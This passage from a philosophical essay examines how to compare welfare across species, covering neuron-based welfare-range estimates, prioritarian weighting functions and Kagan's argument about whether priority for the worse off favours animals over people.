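The exponent could also be much lower. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's essay, found that 0.188 fits the ranges in Fischer's book fairly well. At that value, the average mammal would have about a third of a human's potential. The same neuron count can therefore yield an estimate of a third or less than a hundred-thousandth, depending on the exponent, which brain scans cannot reveal. Neurons may also be the wrong proxy, since many may do cognitive work unrelated to feeling. Budolfson and Spears admit that counting neurons is too simple for many purposes and would let experts replace it with a more complex measure.

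They describe ψ as resting on both empirical and normative considerations, which makes it hard to place in the general formula. If ψ represents how much more welfare an animal can have when it has more neurons, it belongs in w. But someone who raises ψ because she thinks the welfare of simpler animals matters less would be changing s while appearing to estimate w.

### Does hedonism drive the result?

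Many people cannot believe that a chicken's welfare range is a third of a human's. Hedonism helps explain the figure. Humans probably have a much greater variety of feelings than chickens, but on the project's version of hedonism, only the intensity of feelings affects the range. Chickens may be unable to grieve for a friend, for example, but human grief may be no more intense at its worst than the pain of a broken leg.

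Fischer, in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, considers the possibility that chickens and humans have equal welfare ranges. He claims only that such a surprising result would not by itself discredit hedonism or the project's method, not that it is true. Some other theories of welfare also imply equal ranges. If an individual fares well to the extent that it meets the standards of its own species, or that its desires are satisfied, a chicken can fare as well as a human. In a 2022 book, Tatjana Višak likewise argues that differences in cognitive capacity do not give species different capacities for welfare.

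One objection is that if people and animals had equal welfare ranges, utilitarianism would require moving enormous sums from people to animals. Fischer replies that this may be a reason to doubt utilitarianism, but it is not evidence about what chickens feel. Similarly, people should not deny that others are dying of preventable diseases just because those deaths would create demanding duties to help. Given a theory of welfare, the width of a chicken's welfare range is an empirical question, but how much the chicken's welfare should count is still a moral one.

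He also distrusts the intuition that chickens feel less, because people have never been able to check it against the facts. In an experiment by Bratanova and colleagues, people thought the same marsupial was less likely to be able to suffer if they had read that hunters eat it.

Evolutionary reasoning does not settle the question either. A more sophisticated mind might be able to feel worse pain, or it might only distinguish more grades of pain between the same two extremes. In the second case, one animal could distinguish 99 grades below the worst pain and another only 3, but the worst pain would be equally bad for both. Chickens might even need stronger feelings than humans, since they presumably cannot reason about how to avoid future pain.

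This makes equal ranges possible but doesn't make them likely. The project's estimates also rely on a view about the burden of proof. In his reply to Brobin, Fischer says the team preferred an approach that minimises differences between species unless evidence justifies them. Someone who already thinks larger brains probably produce more intense feelings has no reason to accept this burden of proof, and the evidence about traits is too thin to change her mind.

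### Richer theories of welfare

People who reject hedonism often think that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for a person beyond the pleasure they bring. Humans can have much more of some of these goods than chickens can, so theories that count them tend to estimate a larger difference in capacity for welfare between the two species. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism might reduce its estimates for animals by about two thirds but not by much more, because feelings are a large part of welfare on most other theories too. A two-thirds reduction would lower its 2023 median estimate for chickens from 0.332 to about 0.11.

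Whether two thirds is enough depends on how much of a good human life consists in feelings. Someone who thinks that love and achievement are worth far more than any amount of pleasure could rate the best human life hundreds of times better than the best chicken life, and still think that severe pain is about as bad for a chicken as for a human. On that view, humans and chickens would differ most in how good their lives can be, so the choice of theory would matter less for relieving a hen's pain than for deciding whether a very happy hen has as good a life as a flourishing person.

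### Comparing each being with its own best life

All these methods try to put different species on one scale. One could avoid that task by scoring each being's welfare as a share of its own maximum and treating the scores as directly comparable. In the three-being case, the dog would then start out better off than the human, at 0.8 against 0.6, and would gain five times as much from the budget.

Fleurbaey and Leppanen, in *Toward a theory of ecosystem well-being* (2021), argue against normalising welfare by specific capacities in this way. One problem is that an animal capable of only faint pleasure would get a perfect score for feeling it, and so would appear as well off as a human living the best possible human life. But they also don't want to judge every animal by human standards, and would take individual preferences and specialisations into account. For example, being unable to see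 far need not make a mole's life worse if it has no use for distant sights. They think methods for assessing whole communities of species are possible, although many conceptual and practical difficulties remain.

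## Extra weight for the worse off

Even a perfect scale of welfare would not settle how much each unit matters. If a prioritarian can give 4 units of welfare either to someone at 16 or to someone at 60, they help the person at 16. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) contains the best-known statement of this view: "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Most of the literature since then concerns only people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) leaves extending the view to other animals to future research.

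Parfit begins with a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb, stipulating that each unit is an equal benefit at every level. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the second child, although that child has less to gain.

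### The shape of g

With the status multiplier s set to 1, prioritarians rank outcomes by

V = Σ g(w)

where g is strictly increasing (more welfare always adds value) and strictly concave (its graph gets less steep as it rises). The value of g halfway between two levels is therefore higher than the average of its values at those levels, which makes two people at 50 better than one at 80 and one at 20.

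Economists state the same idea as the Pigou-Dalton condition. It counts a transfer of welfare from one person to a worse-off person as an improvement if the second gains exactly as much as the first loses, the first does not end up below the second, and nothing changes for anyone else. For example, it favors moving two people from welfare levels of 10 and 2 to 7 and 5. A total utilitarian is indifferent to this change, since the sum is 12 both times.

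Concavity alone does not determine how much priority the worse off should get. Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson, in which a single number γ sets the strength of the priority:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

At γ = 0 this is total utilitarianism. For higher γ, an extra unit of welfare for someone at level w has a moral weight of w^(−γ), so a unit for the person at 16 counts (60/16)^γ times as much as a unit for the person at 60. The ratio is about 1.9 at γ = 0.5, 3.75 at γ = 1 and 14 at γ = 2. The table shows the effect of the better-off person losing 4 and the worse-off person gaining 4. The last column gives the smallest gain for the worse-off person that would make up for the other's loss.

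| γ | Value lost (60 to 56) | Value gained (16 to 20) | Smallest sufficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.944 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0125 | 0.31 |

The values are comparable only within a row, because each γ has its own units of value.

Prioritarians can disagree about Nagel's family. At γ = 1, comparing sums of logarithms amounts to comparing products, and the suburb is still the better choice, with a product of 225 against the city's 200. The city becomes better only when γ reaches about 1.9. Parfit offers no formula and says that people must use their judgment about how much priority to give the worse off.

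### Equality, priority and leximin

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, might also choose the city, but because they think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians care about how badly off each person is, regardless of how well off others are. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

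This difference leads to what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. Suppose everyone who can see goes blind, and this does nothing for those who were already blind. The inequality is gone, so an egalitarian must say that the change was good in one respect, although it helped nobody. Larry Temkin accepts this implication, but he would not blind anyone, because he thinks other things matter besides equality. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, calls the objection forceful but not decisive.

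The levelling-down objection is more about egalitarians' reasons than about how they rank outcomes. An egalitarian who also values total welfare can hold that levelling down always makes things worse overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that a prioritarian ranking can be reproduced by ranking outcomes by total welfare minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore agree about every choice and disagree only about why it is right.

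When their rankings do differ, the reason can be the level of someone whom the choice does not affect. One egalitarian rule for three people gives the worst off a weight of 3, the next 2 and the best off 1. Able and Baker could be at 50 and 100, or at 54 and 90, while Rick stays at the same level either way. If Rick is at 70, the second option scores higher, by 392 to 390. If he is at 10, the first scores higher, by 230 to 228. On a prioritarian view, Rick adds the same g(w) to both options, so his level makes no difference to their ranking. Economists call this property separability. Parfit defended a similar idea by remarking that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether people should have children now.

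Temkin thinks the welfare of unaffected people can matter. He imagines space travellers who could divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet that needs it. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if the planet's inhabitants are the worst off people in the universe than if they are the best off, even if the inhabitants' welfare is the same in both cases. A prioritarian can reply that when people elsewhere are worse off, it is a pity that the asteroid can't go to them, but the benefit to this planet is just as valuable.

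Parfit also describes two hells without inequality. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute, for a total of about 1,900 years, compared with 1,500 in the first. Parfit thinks the first hell is clearly worse. A total utilitarian must disagree, and an egalitarian cannot appeal to inequality to explain the judgment. A prioritarian can explain it, because each of the fifteen is so much worse off. But someone could also explain it by denying that very brief pains can together outweigh a century of agony, so the example is better evidence against the other two views than for prioritarianism.

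*Leximin* gives the worst off absolute priority. It ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and considers the second worst off only to break a tie. To illustrate the problem with this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Darsh, who has a serious chronic condition and also gets headaches. A pill could either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure the same chronic condition in a thousand people who don't get headaches. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh. The Atkinson functions approach leximin as γ increases. At γ = 5, a gain of less than 0.01 for the person at 16 would make up for the other person's loss of 4. But at any finite γ, enough people with enough to gain can outweigh Darsh's gain.

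### Levels, zero and lives below it

A prioritarian must know both the size of a benefit and how well off its recipient is, and the second may be much harder to discover. A doctor might learn that a drug relieves two patients' pain equally but have no idea which patient has the better life.

The Atkinson functions also require a meaningful zero, so a prioritarian who uses them needs to know where zero lies as well as how much better one life is than another. Adding 10 to everyone's score would not affect a utilitarian's choice between outcomes with the same people in them, because every total would rise equally. But it would move the two people at 16 and 60 to 26 and 70, and at γ = 1 the worse-off person's weight would fall from 3.75 times the other's to about 2.7 times.

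The priority can become extreme when welfare is near zero. At γ = 1, doubling anyone's welfare adds the same value, so raising one person from 0.001 to 0.002 is worth as much as raising another from 30 to 60. The functions also don't work for welfare below zero. Negative numbers have no real logarithm or square root, and at γ = 2 the formula becomes −1/w, which would rank a life at −1 above every life worth living.

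One remedy is to measure welfare from the worst possible life instead of from zero. If that life is at −50, the two people would be at 66 and 110, and at γ = 1 a unit for the worse-off person would count only about 1.7 times as much as one for the other. Another is to replace the Atkinson family with a function such as g(w) = −e^(−aw), which is increasing and concave at every level. With a = 0.03, a unit for the person at 16 counts 3.7 times as much as one for the person at 60, and a unit for someone at −50 counts about 7 times as much as one for the person at 16. These ratios depend only on the distance between two people's levels, so the location of zero no longer matters while the population stays the same. The drawback is that someone at 0 then has the same priority over someone at 44 as someone at 56 has over someone at 100, although the first gap may seem far more urgent.

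### Whole lives or moments

Suppose Ruth is in pain and Jane is happy, but Ruth has the better life as a whole. A doctor can either relieve some of Ruth's pain or give Jane a slightly greater benefit. Parfit distinguishes three prioritarian answers. *Whole-life prioritarians* help Jane because her life is worse overall. *Temporal prioritarians* help Ruth because she is worse off at the time. *Double prioritarians* give some weight to both, so their answer depends on how much worse off Ruth is at the time and how much worse Jane's life is overall.

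Giving priority to relieving pain is different from giving priority to the worse off. Parfit imagines Ruth in pain from the freezing wind on a mountain she has just climbed, but better off at that moment than Jane because of the scenery and her sense of achievement. Someone who would still relieve Ruth's pain first gives priority to suffering, not to the worse-off person. Most prioritarians apply g to welfare over a whole life, so brief agony in a good life may get little extra weight.

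### One patient with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that prioritarians treat risks to one person as if they were conflicts between several people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, each with a probability of one half, and doctors must treat her before they know which. Treatment A would leave her at a welfare level of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. Treatment B would leave her at 2 or 10. B gives her the higher expected welfare, 6 against 5.5. But if g is the square root and the doctors maximise the expected value of g, A scores higher, 2.32 against 2.29. They would therefore choose the treatment with worse prospects for Anandi, although nobody else would benefit.

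Suppose that Bernard has the severe impairment and Chimwala has the slight one, and doctors can either raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or raise Chimwala from 7 to 10. The sums are the same as for Anandi, so this kind of prioritarian must help Bernard if and only if they would choose treatment A for Anandi. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this ignores the separateness of persons, because Anandi could accept the risk of a bad future for the chance of a better one, but Bernard gains nothing from Chimwala's recovery.

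Parfit replies with a case between these two. One of Tom and Ted is at 10 and the other at 80, but the doctors don't know which is which. They can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. The second option has the higher expected gain for each man, 5.5 against 5, but it is certain to leave one of them at 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would help the one at 10. Parfit then removes Ted from the case, which leaves Tom's risks and possible gains unchanged. If Tom turns out to be at 10 and the doctors have not helped him, telling him that their choice had the higher expected gain for him is no better an answer than it was when Ted was in the case.

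This is a good reply to anyone who would help the worse-off man in the case with both Tom and Ted. It doesn't work against someone who would choose the higher expected gain in both cases. Parfit also suggests to that person that people who decide for a patient without knowing his wishes should perhaps be more cautious than he would have to be for himself. If the patient is conscious and prefers the riskier treatment, a prioritarian can respect his choice.

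Other prioritarians concede more, and some say that their principle settles conflicts between people and doesn't apply to Anandi. In *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Thomas Porter argues that priority is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. He grants that it may disregard the unity of a single person's life, but doesn't think this straightforwardly counts against it as a view about distributive justice.

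### Priority for prospects or for outcomes

Anandi's case depends on when we apply g. *Ex post* prioritarians apply g to each person's welfare in every possible outcome and then take the expected value. *Ex ante* prioritarians first calculate each person's expected welfare and then apply g. Under a third rule, we find, for each possible outcome, the welfare level that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then take the expected value of those levels.

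Suppose Carlie and Dave face a coin toss that will put one of them at 80 and the other at 20. A planner could instead put both at 46 for certain. If g is the square root, an outcome with one person at 80 and the other at 20 is exactly as good as one with both at 45.

| Rule | Anandi's treatment | Carlie and Dave |
|---|---|---|
| Ex post | A | 46 each |
| Ex ante | B | coin toss |
| Equivalent level | B | 46 each |

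The ex post rule favors 46 each, which gives both people worse prospects than the coin toss, where each can expect 50. The ex ante rule favors the coin toss, even though the planner knows in advance that either result will be worse than 46 each by her own standards. The third rule avoids both this problem and Anandi's, but it violates separability under risk, so the planner might need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before she could decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit eventually proposed combining ex post and ex ante priority.

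### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi turned this kind of conflict into an argument for utilitarianism. Suppose that society ranks prospects by expected value, and that a prospect is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose also that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of people's welfare, and impartiality makes the weights equal. This rules out a concave g. Egalitarians have the same difficulty, since any view that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton condition can conflict with people's prospects, as in the case of Carlie and Dave.

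Harsanyi also argued that an impartial person should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. If she maximises her expected welfare, she will choose the outcome with the highest average welfare, and so the highest total when the population is fixed. Parfit thinks this argument assumes too much of what it is meant to prove. Someone who bears a great burden so that many better-off people can have small benefits could object that she never had a chance of being one of them.

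Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, start from weaker assumptions. Their first main principle is that one prospect is better than another if it has a better outcome however things turn out. The second implies that two prospects are equally good if each person has the same chances of the same levels of welfare in both. These principles already exclude the egalitarian rule that made Rick's level matter. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether Rick is at 10 or 70. Under that rule, it is best to put Able and Baker at 50 and 100 if Rick is at 10, and at 54 and 90 if he is at 70. The reverse plan would have a worse outcome however the coin lands, so the first principle makes it worse. But Able, Baker and Rick each have the same chances of the same levels under both plans, so the second principle makes the plans equally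 good.

With some technical assumptions, Gustafsson and colleagues show that, for a fixed population, society must maximise the expected sum of an increasing function g of each person's welfare. Total utilitarianism is the simplest case, but g can also be concave, so an ex post prioritarian can accept the theorem. An ex ante prioritarian can't, because she rejects the first principle. An egalitarian may reject the second. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of ending up at 1 or at 0. In one prospect they are certain to end up at the same level, and in the other they are certain to end up at different levels. The second principle treats these prospects as equally good, which Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge is controversial, because only the first guarantees equality. An ex post prioritarian is also indifferent between them, since both are worth g(1) + g(0).

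A utilitarian who wants to derive an unweighted sum from this result needs Harsanyi's assumption that expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for a person. Prioritarians can deny this assumption. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 units may be bad for someone because the possible loss matters more to her than the possible gain. If the value of a prospect for each person is the expected value of g(w), ex post priority never conflicts with people's prospects, and utilitarians sometimes have to choose a prospect that is worse for everyone.

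A utilitarian could reply that g(w) is then the true measure of welfare. John Broome has raised a similar doubt about whether the two views really differ, since anyone can relabel a prioritarian's g(w) as welfare and add it up. The prioritarian needs a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on how people should weigh risks or on which outcomes are morally better. Estimates of pain intensity, such as those behind the Moral Weight Project, would meet that condition if they were reliable.

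## Whether priority to the worse off favours animals over people

In the three-being case, a total utilitarian is indifferent between helping the human and helping the dog, because each would gain 4. A prioritarian who uses g(w) = √w and gives everyone equal status favours the dog. Raising the dog from 16 to 20 adds √20 − √16 ≈ 0.472 to the value of the outcome, while raising the human from 60 to 64 adds √64 − √60 ≈ 0.254. The human would need to gain about 7.5 to match the dog's 4. Yet the dog already has 80% of the welfare a dog can realistically have, while the human has only 60% of the human maximum.

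A stronger priority widens the gap. At γ = 1, the human would need to gain 15 units to match the dog's 4, since going from 60 to 75 is the same proportional increase as going from 16 to 20. At γ = 2, no possible gain would be enough, because even raising the human from 60 to 100, the best life a human can have, would add only 0.0067, against 0.0125 for the dog's 4 units.

### The contented mouse

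Peter Vallentyne raised this problem in *Of Mice and Men* (2005), and Kagan later built his main argument against equal moral status on it. With some simplification, the reasoning they share is:

1. Animals have moral standing, and at any given level of welfare, a unit of an animal's welfare counts as much as a unit of a person's.
2. Most animals have much less welfare than most people, even when their lives go well for animals of their kind.
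3. A benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone with less welfare.
4. So if the same benefit could go to a person or to an animal, it should usually go to the animal, even to a mouse that lives about as well as a mouse can.

In Vallentyne's example, a mouse has a welfare of 1 out of a possible 2, and a human has 100 out of a possible 200. At γ = 1, giving the mouse the best possible mouse life would be as good as giving the human the best possible human life, since either change doubles the recipient's welfare.

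Kagan thinks the conclusion is absurd and rejects the first premise. According to *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett 2021), he calls this the argument from distribution because he thinks other distributive principles could replace the third premise. An egalitarian would object to the gap in welfare between mice and people. A sufficientarian would point out that every mouse falls far below any level that would be enough for a person. Someone who thinks welfare should match desert would ask what people have done to deserve so much more than mice. Kagan imagines a society that took these arguments seriously and put out expensive cheese for mice, seeds for birds and carrots for rabbits.

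A unitarian will find it hard to give up the second premise. She can explain why a rescuer should save a human and not a mouse by saying that the human has far more welfare to lose. But if a human life contains so much more welfare than a mouse's, then mice are among the worst off.

### How much would have to change

Crummett gives two reasons why the argument does not show that governments should buy cheese for mice. First, if mental capacities allow people to flourish more than mice, they presumably also allow people to suffer more, so the worst-off people may be worse off than any mouse. Second, people can usually gain much more than animals can. In the three-being case, a budget large enough to give any one of the beings its best realistic life would add 2.25 (√100 − √60) if spent on the human and still only 0.47 if spent on the dog, so a prioritarian who uses the square root would help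 the human.

Kagan may instead be rejecting the idea that the inequality between mice and people is objectionable in itself, which he says he finds "impossible to take seriously". Crummett reads him this way, so that the objection doesn't depend on whether anyone would have to act differently. It applies better to egalitarians than to prioritarians, because a prioritarian doesn't regard the gap as bad in itself. She says only that if 4 units of welfare could go to the mouse or to the person, the mouse has the stronger claim. Kagan rejects that as well, but someone could think the gap isn't bad in itself and still be unsure who should get the 4 units.

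### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers accept that animals have priority. Horta (2016) argues in *Egalitarianism and Animals* that egalitarians should stop exploiting animals, assist those in the wild, and give priority to animals' interests because animals are worse off than humans. Pacheco Faria (2014) says the same of prioritarians in *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals*. Ingmar Persson and Nils Holtug have also applied distributive principles across species, though Morreale (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Animal Welfare*, describes their results and Vallentyne's as negative.

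In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, Catia Faria answers the objection that extending equality to animals demands too much. She thinks most farmed and wild animals have lives not worth living. In her view, equality is demanding only because the world is so far from what it should be, and any plausible theory would require hard sacrifices in such a world.

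This answer works well for a hen whose life is not worth living. Kagan himself calls the treatment of animals a "moral horror", and almost any theory that counts hens at all gives strong reasons to help them. The answer works less well for the contented mouse. Nothing has gone wrong in the mouse's life, and it has almost everything a mouse could have. Its claim to more depends entirely on comparing its welfare with a person's on one scale. So someone can accept that suffering animals have priority over most people without accepting that contented mice do.

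Animal Ethics, an advocacy group, holds that helping worse-off animals would be more important even if the same resources could make a bigger difference to people. If people were worse off, it says, the reverse would be true. Under prioritarianism, the worse-off animals take priority only until the gain to people is large enough, and that threshold depends on γ and on how far apart the two welfare levels are. With the square root, the human in the case takes priority over the dog once the human's gain exceeds 7.5.

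Fairness might be another reason to accept the conclusion. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar 2025) suggests that animals with a small capacity for welfare may deserve special consideration to compensate for it. Lohmar compares them with disabled people whose lives contain less welfare, and whom a utilitarian policy might systematically pass over in favour of healthy people. The comparison is a better argument against ignoring such animals than for giving them extra weight, and Lohmar uses it mainly for the first, weaker claim.

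### Leaving animals out of the distribution

One could instead keep priority to the worse off but apply it only to people. Matthew Adler, a leading defender of prioritarianism, does this. He thinks one can harm an animal but cannot treat it unfairly, because animals cannot deliberate about norms. In *Priority*, Faria (2023) calls the general strategy of excluding animals from priority the Exclusion Approach.

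Babies cannot deliberate about norms either, so Adler needs some other reason to include them. Morreale objects more fundamentally that prioritarians like Adler distribute welfare, rather than money or rights, because they think welfare is what ultimately matters to an individual, and this reason applies to animals because they have welfare too. Kagan also rejects excluding animals. He finds it hard to see why distribution, if it matters among people, should be completely irrelevant among animals.

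Cases involving only animals support the view that priority to the worse off extends to animals. Suppose a shelter can give the same benefit either to a dog that has spent years on a chain or to one that has always had a good home. Anyone who would help the chained dog, even knowing that the benefits are equal, already applies this priority to animals.

### Denying that animals have much less welfare

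Starting from a commitment to equality or priority, Tatjana Višak argues that any theory of welfare on which humans fare far better than animals must be false, because it would direct resources to animals that are almost as well off as they could be. Suppose a mouse is at 9 out of a possible 10 and a human is at 10 out of a possible 100. If we value welfare by its square root, raising the mouse to 10 adds 0.162 and raising the human to 11 adds 0.154, so the mouse takes priority over a person whose life is going very badly. If welfare instead depended on how close each being came to its own best life, the human would be far worse off than the mouse.

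Višak may be right that we must reject at least one of these assumptions, but her argument doesn't show that it should be the theory of welfare. Fischer's reply about chickens applies here too. An unwelcome shift of resources may be a reason to doubt the moral theory that requires it, in this case prioritarianism or equal status, but it is not evidence about how well animals fare.

Unitarians also face a problem if they deny the gap. If a mouse's life is about as good for the mouse as a human life is for a human, death would seem to deprive each of about as much welfare. A unitarian could reply that the human loses decades and the mouse only months. But then the human has far more welfare over a whole life, so the mouse is again worse off.

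Much depends on whether a prioritarian looks at whole lives or at moments, since animals' shorter lifespans widen the gap in welfare. Morreale, drawing on Holtug, illustrates the difference with a human who lives for four periods and a dog that lives for one:

| | Human's welfare per period | Human's total | Dog's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Second option | 6.25 | 25 | 25 |

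If g is the square root, a whole-life prioritarian prefers the second option, by 10 to 9.5. A temporal prioritarian applies g to each period separately and prefers the first, by 15.8 to 15. Morreale says that temporal prioritarians would choose the second option, but they would prefer the first under any strictly concave g, because both options contain 50 units and the first spreads them evenly over the five periods.

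A temporal prioritarian therefore does not have to compensate dogs for their short lives, but she still has to favour an animal whose present welfare is lower than a person's. That gap may be large if welfare depends heavily on knowledge, friendship or achievement.

### Welfare as a share of capacity

Another response accepts the gap in welfare between people and animals and keeps the priority to the worse off, but changes what counts as being badly off. A welfare level of 16 is terrible for a person but good for a dog. Philosophers use the word *fortune* for how well an individual is doing relative to some appropriate standard. Lohmar traces this idea to Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) and notes that the difficult question is what the standard should be.

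If fortune is measured against the best life a member of the species can have, Vallentyne's mouse and human are equally fortunate, since each has half the well-being of that best life (1/2 and 100/200). Morreale quotes Vallentyne as saying that this would require shifting some resources from fortunate humans to unfortunate mice, and from fortunate mice to unfortunate humans, but no massive transfer from one species to the other.

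In the three-being case, the dog has 0.8 of its capacity and the human has 0.6. The human is now the worse off of the two, so one would expect priority to help the human. But simply replacing w with w/c, where c is capacity, makes matters worse:

- The dog's benefit is worth √1 − √0.8 ≈ 0.106.
- The human's benefit is worth √0.64 − √0.6 ≈ 0.025.

Dividing by capacity raises the value of the dog's benefit from about 1.9 times the human's to more than 4 times. The division shrinks gains as well as levels, and it shrinks the human's gain five times as much as the dog's. This outweighs the extra priority the human gets for starting at a lower level.

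Lohmar describes a problem with counting only relative gains. Suppose that curing one person's headache adds as much welfare as saving a bee's life. Curing the headache is a tiny benefit relative to a human's range of welfare, while saving the bee's life preserves everything the bee has. A rule that ignored relatively small benefits would therefore require saving one bee over sparing all of humanity a headache. Fleurbaey and Leppanen object to normalising welfare on similar grounds, since an animal capable of only faint pleasure could get a perfect score.

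The remedy is to use relative levels to decide who has priority and absolute units to decide how large a benefit is. The expression

V = Σ c × g(w/c)

does this. Its slope with respect to w is the slope of g at w/c, so the weight of one more unit depends only on the share of capacity that its recipient already has. With the square root, the human's 4 units are now worth 2.54 and the dog's 2.11.

People do not always get priority on this view. If the dog were chained up and its welfare were 5, it would have only a quarter of the welfare it is capable of, and the next unit of welfare would count about 1.5 times as much for the dog as for the human. The view still gives strong priority to miserable animals, but none to contented ones.

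The choice of standard remains a problem. Vallentyne imagines a human with a severe cognitive impairment whose innate potential is that of a normal mouse, and asks why morality should be more concerned with this human than with the mouse. Suppose both have a welfare of 1. If each is measured against the norm for its species, the human has 1/200 of a full life and the mouse has 1/2, although their welfare is the same and neither could have had more than 2. If each is measured against its individual capacity, the human is as fortunate as the mouse, and as fortunate as an average person with a welfare of 100. Many people would reject that too, because they think the impairment is itself a misfortune.

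Faria presses this second objection. She reads Vallentyne as proposing that a society equalise welfare relative to cognitive capacities, while Morreale takes Vallentyne's question about the impaired human as a rejection of the species standard. Whichever reading is right, Faria finds it unacceptable for the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities to count for less than similar interests of other people, especially when those with disabilities are suffering.

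### Whether this repair is a hierarchy

Kagan expects attempts to rescue unitarianism from this problem to fail in one of two ways. Either they will have implausible results for people as well, or they will make the importance of an interest depend partly on whose interest it is, which he counts as hierarchy. The capacity-relative formula tests his claim, because

c × √(w/c) = √c × √w

and the right-hand side has the form s × g(w) with a status multiplier of √c. The multiplier is 10 for the human and about 4.5 for the dog. If both were at 16, a unit for the human would count more than twice as much as a unit for the dog.

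Multiplying the other Atkinson functions by capacity in the same way gives a multiplier of c^γ. (At γ = 1 there is also an added constant, which makes no difference as long as the same beings exist with the same capacities.) With the human's multiplier set to 1, the table shows how low the dog's multiplier must be for the human's 4 units to take priority, and what it is on the capacity-relative view.

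| γ | Dog's multiplier must be below | Dog's multiplier on the capacity-relative view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.04 |

The stronger the priority for the worse off, the steeper a hierarchy of moral status has to be to put the human first. A fixed discount for dogs, such as 0.5, gives the result Kagan wants only if that priority is fairly weak. The capacity-relative view automatically adjusts the discount to the strength of the priority.

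Kagan is therefore right by his own definition. When two beings at the same level of welfare can gain the same amount, the gain counts for more if it goes to the one with the greater capacity, which unitarians deny.

A defender of the formula could answer that the two beings are not equally badly off in the sense that matters. A human at 80 and a dog at 16 both have 0.8 of their capacity, and a unit of welfare counts the same for either. The apparent multiplier, c^γ, also comes from the priority given to the worse off. A total utilitarian using the formula would set γ = 0, which makes c^γ equal to 1 for everyone, so every unit would still count equally. Kagan's hierarchy goes further by giving less weight to a dog's pain even when nobody's level of welfare is at issue. The repair supports a hierarchy in how to distribute welfare, but someone could accept it and still think that a unit of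 pain is equally bad for a dog and for an equally fortunate human.

Anyone who adopts the formula to put people ahead of dogs also has to accept its results for beings with greater capacities than people. The artificial mind in the case has only half the welfare it is capable of. One more unit of welfare for it would count slightly more than one for the human, although it already has more than eight times as much welfare as the human.

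### Weighting animals' claims directly

Kagan would rather openly give animals' distributive claims less weight. How this works depends on the distributive principle. On a sufficiency view, the threshold for a mouse could be much lower than the one for a person, so that an ordinary mouse has enough. A mouse below its threshold would still fall short by much less than a person at the same level of welfare. On a desert view, people might deserve more welfare than mice simply because they are people. These changes remove or shrink the mouse's claim, but they presuppose a difference in moral status, and the only support for that difference so far is that the alternative is absurd.

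Morreale proposes a different basis for the discount, adapted from the philosopher Christoph Lumer. Lumer derives priority for the worse off from compassion, which he thinks is stronger towards those who are worse off. Morreale adds that people feel more sympathy for members of their own species, and that this might justify giving less value to benefits for animals. But people also tend to feel more sympathy for their own nation or ethnic group, and few prioritarians would give foreigners' welfare less weight for that reason. The proposal therefore needs some basis other than sympathy for deciding which differences in sympathy are legitimate.

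### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett attacks the intuition behind Kagan's argument. In fantasy stories, elves have roughly the same mental capacities as humans, so on Kagan's view they would have roughly the same moral status. Elves also live many times longer and have far more welfare over their lives, so equality, priority and desert all seem to require society to favour humans heavily. Yet when fictional societies discriminate between elves and humans, readers usually see it as something like racism.

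An elven philosopher could use Kagan's reasoning to argue that humans must have a lower status than elves, but few humans would be persuaded. The argument would be that if humans had the same status, elves would have to make enormous sacrifices for them, which is absurd.

Greenland sharks, a real example, live for roughly 300 to 500 years, while mice live for one or two. Crummett supposes, for the sake of argument, that they have similar mental capacities; if they don't, another pair of species would do. If a zookeeper could improve either the sharks' tank or the mouse enclosure, and the sharks would benefit much more, the mice's short lives would hardly make the zookeeper feel a strong pull to help them instead. Kagan's hierarchy cannot explain this, because it gives both species the same status.

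Crummett thinks distributive claims can arise between members of different species. If elves lived longer than humans because society gave them medicine that it denied to humans, the inequality would be objectionable. He concludes that people tend to discount inequalities when nature causes them. The gap in life expectancy between black and white Americans strikes people as unjust because racism causes it, whereas a similar gap between people with good and bad genes bothers them much less.

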